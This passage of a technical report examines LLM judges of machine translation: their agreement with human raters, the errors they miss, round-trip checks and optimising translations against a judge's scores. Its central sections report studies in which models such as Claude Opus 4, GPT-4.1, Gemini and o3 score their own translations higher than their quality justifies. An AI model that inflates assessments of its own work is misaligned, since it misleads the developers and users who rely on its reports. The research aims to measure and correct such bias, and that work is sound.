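If two raters' scores correlate at r, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with one rater's at √r, because only the rater's scores contain error. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* cites a typical correlation of 0.48 between ESA raters, so a perfect judge would reach √0.48, or about 0.69. A judge that reached 0.48 would be about as accurate as a single human rater, provided that its errors are independent of the rater's.

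A judge that beats the usual agreement between people is therefore not necessarily better than careful human evaluation. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash's correlation with native speakers' scores was 0.87 for French and Indonesian, 0.80 for Ukrainian, 0.74 for Javanese and 0.73 for Khmer. All five are above 0.69, so 0.48 can't be the right benchmark for this data. Either the raters were more consistent than usual or the translations varied more in quality. The second explanation is plausible because the translations came from models of very different sizes, and the smallest sometimes wrote in the wrong language, an obvious failure that is easy for everyone to mark down.

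Tencent compared TransRubric with ten annotators, all majoring in English, on 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the standard. TransRubric, this time using two open Chinese models, agreed with the standard on which translation was better in 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of the ten did better than TransRubric, with the best at 61.3%.

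TransRubric beat the average annotator even though the standard started from the annotators' own scores, which should have favoured them. But with 651 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, too wide to separate TransRubric from the best annotators. Guessing would give about 50%, so none of the raters followed the standard closely. The translations may have been too similar in quality to rank reliably.

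TransRubric's scores for the same translation also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points between the ten annotators. However, this compares one judge's repeated answers with the opinions of ten people. If the annotators' errors are independent, averaging their ten scores would reduce the random error from 15.6 points to about 4.9, but averaging ten runs of TransRubric would not remove the errors it has learned.

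Consistent scoring can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than human ratings would. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that the difference is statistically significant. The required gap was 1.5 points for GPT-4.1's scores and 6.1 points for human scores. If GPT-4.1 scores a new model 2 points higher than the old one, the difference may therefore be significant in its scores but not in human scores.

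### Whose translations the judges score

WMT mostly tests judges on translations that other models wrote and that the judges did not help choose. Each judge scores around 20 systems per language pair, few if any of which are closely related to it. However, some entrants tune their systems to score well with automatic judges, and COMET22 matched human ratings more closely when Lavie and colleagues left out such systems. A judge's overall result can also hide a preference for its own translations, because these make up only a small part of the test.

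A model that chooses among its own candidates also has a harder task than a WMT judge, because its candidates are usually more alike than translations from different systems. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the quality of different systems' translations of a passage has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 10/√(100 + 64), or 0.78. If the quality of one model's candidates has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to 3/√(9 + 64), or 0.35.

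This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors when judging its own translations as when judging other models'. If it also overlooks the mistakes it tends to make as a translator, the correlation will be even lower. A developer therefore can't use Gemini 3.6 Flash's segment result of 0.736 to determine how well the model would choose among its own translations.

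## Whether judges favour their own translations

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own translations, or those of a closely related model, higher than their quality justifies. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 judge their own translations and each other's. Each model ranked itself first. They can't all be the best translator, but it is hard to work out how much of each model's lead was undeserved.

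### Three models rank one another

Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text scored its translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues converted the scores for each text into ranks, where 1 is best, and averaged them:

| Translator | Gemini writes and judges | GPT-4.1 writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
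|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

The ranks in each column add up to much less than 6 (1 + 2 + 3), which means that many translations got equal scores and shared the better rank. Xu and colleagues define a model's bias as:

bias = rank the model gives itself − average rank the other models give it

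Claude ranks its own translations 1.123, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 rank them 1.564 and 1.782. Claude's bias is therefore 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. The negative sign means that Claude ranks its translations better than the others do. The bias is −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT-4.1.

This formula uses the other models' opinion in place of true quality. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a firmer basis, and the substitution can badly distort the result. Suppose that models A, B and C translate equally well. A and B each rank themselves first and the other two joint second, while C fairly ranks all three joint first. A ranks itself 1 and gets a 2 from B and a 1 from C, so its bias is −0.5, and B's is the same. C ranks itself 1 and gets a 2 from both others, so its bias is −1, and it looks the most biased even though it is the only fair judge.

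Claude ranked its own translations well ahead of the others, so it was not a fair judge of this kind. But the lead it gave itself over the average of its two rivals was 0.36 ranks, which is between GPT-4.1's 0.42 and Gemini's 0.32. Claude's much larger bias under the formula comes mainly from the low ranks the other two models gave it, which may partly reflect their preference for their own translations.

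### Texts that suit their author

A model that writes its own test can gain an advantage even if it judges fairly, because its texts may be easier for it to translate than for other models. To separate this advantage from bias in judging, Xu and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, the models wrote the texts but MetricX scored the translations. In the other, the models judged translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, a public collection.

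| Test | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, MetricX scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| People write the texts, model judges | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the texts and the bias from judging the translations compound, because each model's bias was significantly larger when it did both than when it only wrote the texts. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more bias when they judged translations of human-written texts. The texts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are better evidence that judging is biased than that the two biases add up.

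Each model had an advantage on the texts it wrote, partly because the prompt asked for a translation along with each text, so the model could avoid writing anything it would struggle to translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without having to supply translations, MetricX's error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49. But the bias remained when the models wrote only the source texts.

The models also tended to repeat themselves in languages they handled poorly. Gemini fell into a repetitive loop in 22% of its Aymara and Bemba texts. One text about mobile phones repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole string without the repetition, as part of "carrying out various other activities". But Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 90% of its own faulty Aymara texts, compared with 94% for each of the other models, so dropping repetition can explain only a little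 of the bias.

Using more varied texts made the test fairer but did not correct the models' bias as judges. From each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 least similar. With MetricX as the judge, switching to the more varied set reduced the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1. Claude's went from −0.205 to slightly positive. When the models themselves were the judges, GPT-4.1's bias barely changed and Claude's was still −0.600.

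### Why the bias depends on the language

The bias largely disappeared when the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara. It ranged from −0.15 to +0.14, compared with −0.16 to −0.62 when they translated into English. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the texts, since all three models write varied English but each relies on its own narrow set of phrases in Bemba or Aymara.

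That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar for human-written texts. The judges' bias was between −0.30 and −0.44 for translations into English, but between −0.11 and +0.10 for translations out of English. Another possible cause is that a model misreads the same words when it translates and when it judges, which is much less likely when the source is in English.

For Chinese–English, each model still scored its own translations highest on average, but only by a tiny margin. Gemini gave its own translations 6.000 and those of both other models 5.998. Claude had the largest margin, giving its own translations 5.633 and Gemini's 5.584. These scores are so close to the maximum of 6 that a larger bias may not show.

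Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The models wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers:

| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Gemini and Claude were biased mainly in Bemba, as in the translation tests. GPT-4.1's bias was about the same in all three languages, so poor knowledge of a language can't be the only cause.

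The three judges agreed much more closely on other models' translations. In Bemba, they all ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen 3 third. Gemini didn't noticeably favour Gemma, even though both come from Google. It gave Gemma an average rank of 1.125, compared with 1.110 from GPT-4.1 and 1.160 from Claude. However, the quality gaps between Gemma, Mistral and Qwen were large, and a small bias would not have changed their order.

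### A model that ranks itself first may be right

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies of self-preference because they could count a correct preference as bias. For example, a model whose output is always better than a much weaker model's should always prefer its own.

Having the models judge each other solves only part of the problem. Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of the translation's quality, the judge's general leniency and a bonus b that it gives only to itself. Two models then score each other's translations as follows:

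| Judge | Score for A's translations | Score for B's translations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 82 | 84 |

A puts itself 10 points ahead, while B puts A 2 points behind. Leniency raises both scores in a row equally, so it cancels out of each difference, and quality cancels when we compare the rows:

b_A + b_B = (90 − 80) − (82 − 84) = 12

We can calculate the total self-preference from the scores, but not how much of it comes from each model. If people find A's translations 4 points better than B's, each model overrates its own by 6 points. If people find them 10 points better, A is fair and B overrates its own by 12.

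Human ratings are the most direct way to settle whether judges favour their own translations, as long as people rate the same translations. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) replaces simple subtraction with a statistical model that estimates self-preference while allowing for quality as judged by a third party. This method can combine many judges and systems, but its estimate still depends on the third party. If the third party undervalues a model's style, that model will seem to overrate itself.

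Ratings aren't needed when a task has checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models judge answers to questions with known solutions. A model's preference for its own answer is harmful only when that answer is wrong. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were better. Harmful preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge answered badly, and it became less common when the judge reasoned at length before deciding.

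The finding about badly answered questions counts against self-assessment, because a check is most useful on those questions. It also doesn't show whether the judge favours its own answers or can't tell that they are wrong. To find out, researchers would have to test whether it approves equally wrong answers from other models just as often. Most sentences have many acceptable translations, so this method applies to translation only where a detail is clearly right or wrong.

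### Comparisons with people and with other judges

*DiscoX* (2025), a test of long, specialised Chinese–English translations, compares three judges with human experts. All scores are out of 100:

| Translator | Experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | o3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 75.0 |
| Claude 4 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| o3 | 51.7 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
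| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 63.0 | 72.8 |

OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, although the experts ranked them third and the other two judges ranked them last. Part of its high score for itself reflects general leniency, since it also scored the other three translators an average of 16.3 points higher than the experts did. It scored itself 25.8 points higher than the experts did, about 9.6 points more than that leniency explains.

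Gemini also ranked itself first, but so did the experts. Relative to the experts' scores, it scored its own translations about 4.5 points lower than the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored its own 4.6 points higher by the same measure, which looks like a moderate bias. But Gemini scored DeepSeek-R1's translations higher by even more, 6.6 points, so they probably have some quality that language models reward more than the experts do. With only four translators, we shouldn't read much into the smaller differences.

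Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, had people and seven language models choose between pairs of translations into Chinese, from English and from Russian. In both language pairs, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 chose translations by slightly older versions of themselves more often than people chose those translations. Gao and colleagues also compared the two with the other language models, which helps to rule out a preference that all such models share. These languages have plenty of training data, so a judge can favour translations by related models even in languages it handles well.

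*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) cites earlier studies that observed the same tendency outside translation, in dialogue benchmarks based on GPT-4 and in text summarisation.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) found a much smaller effect in *M-GATE*. They had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then scored how well the meaning had survived on a scale from 1 to 5. For every result, Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two. By this measure, judges scored their own output 0.035 points too high (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.056). Judges also favoured models from the same company to a similar degree, but this effect came mostly from the Google judge.

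On a 100-point scale, 0.035 points becomes about 0.9, less than a tenth of o3's bonus. But the judges in *M-GATE* had a far easier job. They compared two English texts, one of which was the original and in effect a trusted reference, so they couldn't be misled by a poor understanding of Fijian or Dzongkha. This comparison also has no human baseline, so any undeserved credit that all three judges gave to the same output would not show up.

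Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *MITRA-Swarm*, report a larger gap for translations from Sanskrit. Their system uses a Gemma model both to translate and to decide which drafts need more work, while GPT-4o mini separately scores the finished translations. In all 12 versions of the system, Gemma's scores were higher than GPT-4o mini's, by 1.9 to 6.8 points out of 100. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-preference, but Gemma may simply be more lenient than GPT-4o mini. Every translation came from the Gemma family, so the results don't show how Gemma would have scored translations from other sources.

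A fixed difference in leniency wouldn't explain why the gap was more than three times as large in some versions as in others. But in some versions Gemma also chose among drafts, and the draft a judge scores highest tends to be one it has overrated. The experiment therefore shows that a system's internal judge can be too generous, but not that it favours its own family.

### Why the measurements differ

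The estimates differ partly because they use different units. Xu and colleagues measure bias in ranks, which record how often a model comes out ahead but not by how much. If a judge gives its own translation 6 and every rival translation 5, the rivals rank joint second, just as they would if each had scored 1. A slight but consistent preference can therefore produce a large bias in ranks but a small one in points.

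Whether a model favours its own translations also depends on the language. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured itself when judging translations from Aymara, Bemba and Luo. It did not do so for Kurdish, for which it probably had more training data, or in *DiscoX*'s Chinese–English test. Judges can also differ on the same language pair, as o3 and Gemini did in *DiscoX*. A result for one model in one language pair is therefore weak evidence about any other combination.

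Even a small bonus for its own translations could make GPT-4.1 appear significantly better than an equally good rival. At WMT25, a lead of 1.5 points in the scores it gave was usually significant, so 2 undeserved points could be enough. Scoring more passages wouldn't help, because that reduces random error but leaves the bonus unchanged.

### Recognition, familiarity or the same misreading

One proposed cause of this preference is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model was at telling its own text from text by people and other models, the more strongly it preferred its own. They trained models to identify their own text almost perfectly. They also trained models on other properties of the text to check whether something besides recognition could explain the link.

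These experiments make it plausible that recognition can cause self-preference, but they don't show that it does in ordinary translation judging. A translator has less freedom than someone writing a summary or an answer, so translations probably carry fewer traces of their author. Recognition might still explain why the bias Xu and colleagues found was strongest for translations into English, where each model has a well-developed style.

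Another explanation is familiarity. Xu and colleagues cite work by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri that attributes self-preference to a liking for text with low perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. In the earlier "Kater" example, the wrong translation with the cat had a perplexity of about 1.5, and the correct one with the hangover about 5. A judge that rewards low perplexity would tend to score the wrong translation higher.

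Models usually write text that they find probable, so a judge that prefers probable text would favour its own work without recognising it. It would also favour other text it finds probable, including text from closely related models. *Play Favorites* cites a study by Stureborg and colleagues in which language models gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity. But prompted scores do not necessarily follow a model's probabilities. When Marashian and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their translations, the answers were almost unrelated to the models' probabilities.

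The remedy depends on the cause. If the bias comes from recognition or familiarity, having another model reword the translations before judging should reduce it. Xu and colleagues suggest this for machine-written test material, but warn that it may introduce the second model's own bias. Rewording would not help if the bias comes from a misreading, because the reworded translation would keep the wrong meaning. No experiment described here has compared the causes directly in translation.

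### Whether rubrics help

A rubric breaks a judgment into specific criteria or questions, which should leave less room for favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal et al., 2026) examines this issue. In translation, favouritism seems to depend on whether the rubric contains any information about the right answer.

Giving judges general criteria has not prevented self-preference. Xu and colleagues gave their judges a description of each score from 1 to 6, covering accuracy, grammar, terminology and other qualities, and all three models still ranked themselves first. The judges in *FiRE* compared faithfulness, fluency and style separately, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 favoured their own series on all three.

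The rubrics in *DiscoX* were more specific, because experts wrote a list of checks for each text. One check requires the Chinese word "yuanzi" to be translated as "the park" or "Ditan Park", not as "garden". A judge can hardly pass its own mistake on such a check. But the checks cover only part of the accuracy score, and the judge also has to look for other errors and assess fluency and style, which left o3 enough leeway to rank itself first.

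The judges in *M-GATE* received the original English sentence, usually along with a statement of the meaning the translation had to preserve, and for the hardest sentences, some scored examples. They showed the least self-preference, which fits the idea that a rubric helps by supplying outside evidence. But the task was also different, so we can't attribute the result to the rubric alone.

### What a constant bonus changes

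Suppose a judge scores each of its own translations 3 points too high. This distorts both comparisons with other systems and decisions based on a fixed pass mark. If a company publishes without review every translation that scores at least 85, it will publish translations that deserve only 82.

However, the bonus doesn't change the ranking when a model chooses among its own candidates, because it raises all their scores equally. The ranking can still be wrong if the judge overrates some candidates more than others, especially those with mistakes it can't detect.

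## Errors that the model and its judge both miss

A judge with no preference for its own work can still approve a mistake if it would have made the same one. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* includes a German translation of a Czech text about a "pilníkárna", a workshop that made iron files. The translation uses "Bürstenfabrik", which means "brush factory". If the model has learned this wrong meaning, it will also accept the word when it grades the translation.

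The table compares this judge with one that knows the word but adds 5 points to its own translations. The scores are invented:

| Translation | Deserved score | Judge that favours itself | Judge that misreads the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, with "brush factory" | 60 | 65 | 95 |
| Another model's, with "brush factory" | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| Another model's, with "file factory" | 95 | 95 | 60 |

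The second judge gives the same mistake the same score whichever model made it, so a test for self-preference would find no problem, and hiding which model wrote each translation would not help. But this judge does more damage than the first, because it ranks the only correct translation last.

### What planted errors can show

Researchers can find out which errors a judge misses by planting errors in translations. A challenge set pairs good translations with faulty versions, and a judge passes an item if it gives the faulty version the lower score. The researchers already know which version is worse, so nobody has to rate the translations.

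*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) describes one of the largest such collections, ACES, which covers 68 kinds of accuracy problem in 146 language pairs. Some items have an ambiguous reference, so only the source shows which translation is right. In a test of 47 judges, those that relied on references often failed to use the source, and wording that resembled the reference misled them.

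A model that catches most of the planted errors in a challenge set may still miss most of its own, because the two kinds of error can differ. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 sentences. Ten are slips, such as a skipped word, and 40 involve words whose meaning it has learned wrongly. If it catches nine of the slips and none of the other mistakes, it finds 18% of its own mistakes. But if researchers plant errors by changing words that the model knows, it may catch 90% of them. Failures on challenge sets are more informative, since a judge that misses a planted error will probably miss the same error in real translations.

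### Nonsense, empty output and the wrong language

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, tested WMT25 judges on Japanese-to-Chinese news translations from six versions of a system, saved at different stages of its training. The earliest version produced almost pure nonsense, yet UvA-MT, which scores translations by a model's own probabilities, gave it scores about as high as those of the contest's strong systems. A likely reason is that the nonsense was repetitive, which makes each next word easy to predict. CometKiwi22 and MetricX-25 were also unreliable at ranking the worst versions.

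Another test paired an empty source with ordinary Chinese text, as if a system had invented a translation from nothing, and real sources with empty output. A third used 18 Japanese passages that should have become Chinese. One version of each was entirely in English, and the other mixed English with Chinese. The table shows the results for three judges that used no reference:

| Judge | Text for an empty source | Empty output for a real source | All-English version scored higher |
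|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | Always its lowest score | Mostly very low, but some scores in the top half of its range | 0 of 18 |
| Polycand-2, which also receives two other translations | Some long texts near the middle of its usual range | No clear pattern | 1 of 18 |
| UvA-MT | Some long texts near the middle of its usual range | Always the same very low score | 17 of 18 |

CometKiwi22 also scored the all-English version higher in 17 of the 18 cases. MetricX-25 did so in 16, even though it had a Chinese reference. The English text had the right meaning, so a judge that compares meanings across languages may penalize it only slightly. These samples are tiny, but each judge was very consistent.

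The judges fail in such different ways that no single fix would cover every failure. The prompted model detected invented text and the wrong language every time, but gave good scores to some passages that had no translation. A program can detect empty output, and usually the wrong language, without judging the translation.

### Negations and names

Small changes can be more dangerous than nonsense because the sentence still reads well. If a translation drops the "not" from "Do not open the valve", nearly every word is still right. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in translated farm machinery manuals, cites a test in which even a strong quality estimation model failed to detect when negations were removed or words were replaced by their opposites.

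The same paper reports results from a 2021 WMT task on detecting critical errors, meaning changes of meaning with consequences for health, safety, law or money. The best detector for English–German reached a Matthews correlation of only 0.55. A detector would score about that if 100 of 1,000 translations contained critical errors and it caught 60 of them while wrongly flagging 40 other translations. Judges have improved since then, but users could not have relied on that detector to approve safety instructions.

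Names seem harder than negations for trained judges. When Kim and colleagues reversed a negation in the reference, MetricX-24 gave the translation a better score than with the intact reference in only 4% of segments. When they swapped the names, this happened in 23%. For xCOMET-XXL, another trained judge, the figures were 7% and 27%. Both judges also received the source, which contained the right names. However, the implausibly large rise in chrF scores occurred with the name swaps, so these figures need confirmation too.

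Some name errors only show up over a whole document, for example when a translation gives one person two different names. FACET had GPT-4.1 mini check entire documents for such inconsistencies. This changed the scores of 10% of segments but left the ranking of systems almost unchanged. The model found few inconsistencies and struggled to keep track of names over long texts, so the small effect doesn't mean such errors are rare.

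A judge can also miss an error because part of the text never reaches it. Machine Translate's listing of the WMT26 programme includes a paper called *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes*. A tokeniser is the program that splits text into the pieces a model processes. If it drops a character, two translations that differ only in that character will get the same score.

### Whether judges use the source

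A judge can hardly detect a mistranslation if the source has little effect on its scores. Gain and colleagues tested this with judges that receive a source, a translation and a reference. They took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence. For German–English, COMET's average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Over all the language pairs, the reference had more than ten times as much effect as the source. xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 could also be far more sensitive to the reference than to the source.

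If the reference also contains the mistake "brush factory", a judge that mostly compares the translation with the reference will approve the error and penalise "file factory". A reference can also resolve an ambiguity in the source. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could belong to either man. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity may lose points even though it is more faithful to the source. Gain and colleagues therefore argue that judges should treat the source as the main evidence and the reference only as an aid.

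Their experiment gave COMET a matching reference for each translation even when the source was wrong, so it doesn't show how well a reference-free judge, which has only the source to compare with, uses that source. But such judges can also make too little use of it. UvA-MT and Polycand-2 gave middling scores to text with no source, and at WMT25 a judge that was given only the translation beat CometKiwi22.

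The evidence on prompted language models as judges is mixed and partly old. *Lost in the Source Language* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), as summarised by Gain and colleagues, found that references consistently made these judges more accurate, while the source sometimes didn't help or even made them less accurate. Newer models probably use the source better, since a reference made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. A direct test would be to replace the source with a different text while a current model judges without a reference. If the score barely changed, the judge would mostly be rating how well the translation reads.

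### A preference for machine-like text

Judges may also penalise good human translations for not looking like machine output. FACET's judge, GPT-4.1 mini, ranked about 30 entries in some WMT26 language pairs. Post-edited translations, which are machine translations corrected by people, had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3.

These averages cover different language pairs, because WMT had post-edited translations for six pairs and translations from scratch for seven. Only Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both. For both pairs, the judge ranked the post-edited translation first and the one from scratch 15th, so the gap doesn't come from the choice of languages.

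The paper offers two explanations. The judge may give polished text higher scores than a first draft, which would be fair. Or it may score translations more leniently when they stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited machine output does, and penalise the freer choices in translations written from scratch. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations without human ratings.

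Earlier human ratings make it quite plausible that the judge's ranking was fair. Kim and colleagues report that in the 2024 contest, where no reference translation came first, human raters placed the two English–German references sixth and ninth out of 19 entries, though they placed the Japanese–Chinese one second out of 15. A rank of 15th out of about 30 is not far below the English–German results. A middling rank for a human translation is therefore not enough to show that a judge is biased, though readers of literary translations have strongly preferred human versions that automatic judges marked down.

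The rankings for very small languages look less trustworthy. From English into Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, the judge put OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B first and the human translation 15th, though the model's average rank over all its language pairs was only 18.4. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, also comes from OpenAI, so the two may share the same mistakes about Ladin. It is also possible that GPT OSS 120B is unusually good at Ladin, and only people who know the language could tell.

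Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, separate style from quality more cleanly. Translationese is text that bears the marks of translation. They had GPT-4o choose between human-written text and a machine version of the same text, made by translating it into another language and back. They used 200 examples in each of 30 languages and asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped. Their measure counts only the pairs for which the judge made the same choice both times:

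bias = pairs where it chose the machine version twice ÷ pairs where it made the same choice twice

If the judge made the same choice twice for 150 pairs and picked the machine version in 90 of them, the bias would be 60%. The second translation can easily lose some of the original's meaning and cannot add to it. Preferring the machine version is therefore a mistake, unless the second translation tidies up a badly written original.

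GPT-4o showed little of this bias in languages with plenty of training data, but much more in languages with little training data. It tended to choose the machine version when that version was easier to predict from an English translation, or when the model's internal representation of it was closer to that of English text. These correlations don't prove the cause, but when Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to separate these two features from the rest of its judgment, its bias fell substantially.

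The result is a reason for caution about self-assessment in small languages. A model that learned a language mainly through English will tend to write it in an English-like way, and may then wrongly rate that style as good when judging its own output.

### Errors shared between companies

One remedy is to use another company's model as the judge, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes. A grammar test by Burkert and colleagues provides some evidence on whether they do. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, putting an error in half of the sentences, and kept only those that at least two of five models misjudged. The models came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. For example, four of the five misjudged a Khmer sentence that used the wrong counting word for two sets of clothes.

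This selection could have made the test unfairly hard for the five companies whose models helped to select the sentences. To check, Burkert and colleagues took each company in turn and rescored every model on only the sentences whose selection had not depended on that company's model. Meta's models gained 0.11 in Matthews correlation relative to other models, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. Later Grok models from xAI also gained, although only an earlier one had helped to select the sentences. New models evidently keep some of their predecessors' mistakes, so a newer model from the same family is not an independent judge.

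For Google and OpenAI, the changes were only +0.02 and −0.01. Sentences that had fooled other companies' models were about as hard for their models as sentences that had fooled their own. The best of the 53 models tested, most of which had no part in choosing the sentences, reached a correlation of only 0.36. We would expect a much higher correlation on ordinary text, because the linguists picked the hardest sentences they had. But the result suggests that when two models make the same mistake, a third company's model will often make it too.

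The models also accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected correct ones, so a second judge is likely to approve the same bad sentences as the first. Shared weakness in small languages can also harm training. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, report that training on a language model's scores made their system worse in a few languages with little training data, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages.

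Better models may share a larger proportion of their remaining errors. Suppose two models each make 15 mistakes, of which ten are slips that the other avoids and five involve a rare word that both misread. A third of each model's mistakes are shared. If both improve until each makes only two slips but still misreads four of the rare words, two-thirds are shared. Each model now makes far fewer mistakes, but the other is less likely to catch any given one.

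A model from another company is still the better choice of judge, because it avoids the mistakes shared by models in the same family and any preference a model has for its own output. But neither it nor a panel of judges can avoid mistakes that come from shared training text or from having too little text in the language.

### Translating there and back

In round-trip translation, the judge compares the original English with the English that comes back, so it doesn't need to know the other language. Burkert and colleagues used this method in *M-GATE*, with the same model translating in both directions. The average score from the three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional annotators. This agreement supports the judges' comparison of the English texts, but it doesn't test the intermediate translation.

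A mistake can cancel itself out when the model translates its output back into the original language. If a model believes that "pilníkárna" means "brush factory", it may translate "brush factory" into Czech as "pilníkárna" and then translate that back as "brush factory". The English matches the original, even though a Czech reader would understand "pilníkárna" as a factory that makes files (the tool). A sentence that the model leaves in English will also come back unchanged.

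Idioms can hide errors in the same way. A word-for-word translation of "It's raining cats and dogs" could come back as "raining cats and dogs", which matches the original. Burkert and colleagues nevertheless give this sentence as an example of a test for literal translation, on the grounds that a word-for-word version would not come back as "raining heavily". In their trials, leading models scored near the maximum on idioms. This may mean that the models translated the idioms well, or that literal translations came back as the original wording.

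Round trips are better at revealing lost information, because the model can only guess at what the first translation left out when it translates back. In these trials, round trips most consistently failed to preserve who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed". Numbers and dates rarely went wrong.

The scores also have a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of web text, so errors that cancel out don't hide the models' general weakness in small languages. These errors are a bigger problem for deciding whether a particular sentence is right.

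Back-translation is a stronger check when a different model does it. If the second model correctly translates "pilníkárna" as "file factory", someone who reads only English can see that it no longer matches the original "brush factory", but can't tell which model was wrong. If the second model has learned the same wrong meaning, the back-translation will still say "brush factory" and the reader won't see the mistake.

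## What happens when translations are chosen or trained to please the judge

The mistakes a judge misses matter more when developers use its scores to decide what a system produces. If a judge occasionally approves a wrong name, the system's average score changes little, but a search for high-scoring translations can repeatedly select the wrong names it approves. Developers mainly optimise translations against a judge through reranking, minimum Bayes risk decoding and reinforcement learning.

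### Three ways to optimise a score

Reranking is the selection method from the earlier best-of-n calculations: the program keeps whichever candidate a reference-free judge scores highest.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric even though there is no reference. Each candidate takes a turn as the reference, and the program keeps the candidate with the best average score. If the model writes N candidates y₁ … y_N, and u(y, y′) is the metric's score for y with y′ as the reference:

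MBR choice = the candidate y that maximises (1/N) × [u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … + u(y, y_N)]

Take part of the German sentence about the hangover, with invented scores from 0 to 100:

| Candidate | Scored against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "he only has a bad hangover" | 100 | 90 | 50 | 80.0 |
| B: "he just has a bad hangover" | 90 | 100 | 40 | 76.7 |
| C: "he only has a powerful cat" | 50 | 40 | 100 | 63.3 |

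MBR chooses A, which is closest on average to the whole set. The mistranslation loses because only one candidate contains it. If B had been "he just has a powerful cat", two of the three candidates would have contained the cat, and C would have won. MBR therefore protects against a model's occasional slips but not against the mistakes it usually makes.

Reranking 100 candidates requires 100 scores, while MBR requires 10,000. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the number of MBR scores by reranking first and applying MBR only to the top-ranked candidates.

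Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In one common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of translations of the same sentence and a judge scores them. Each translation then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

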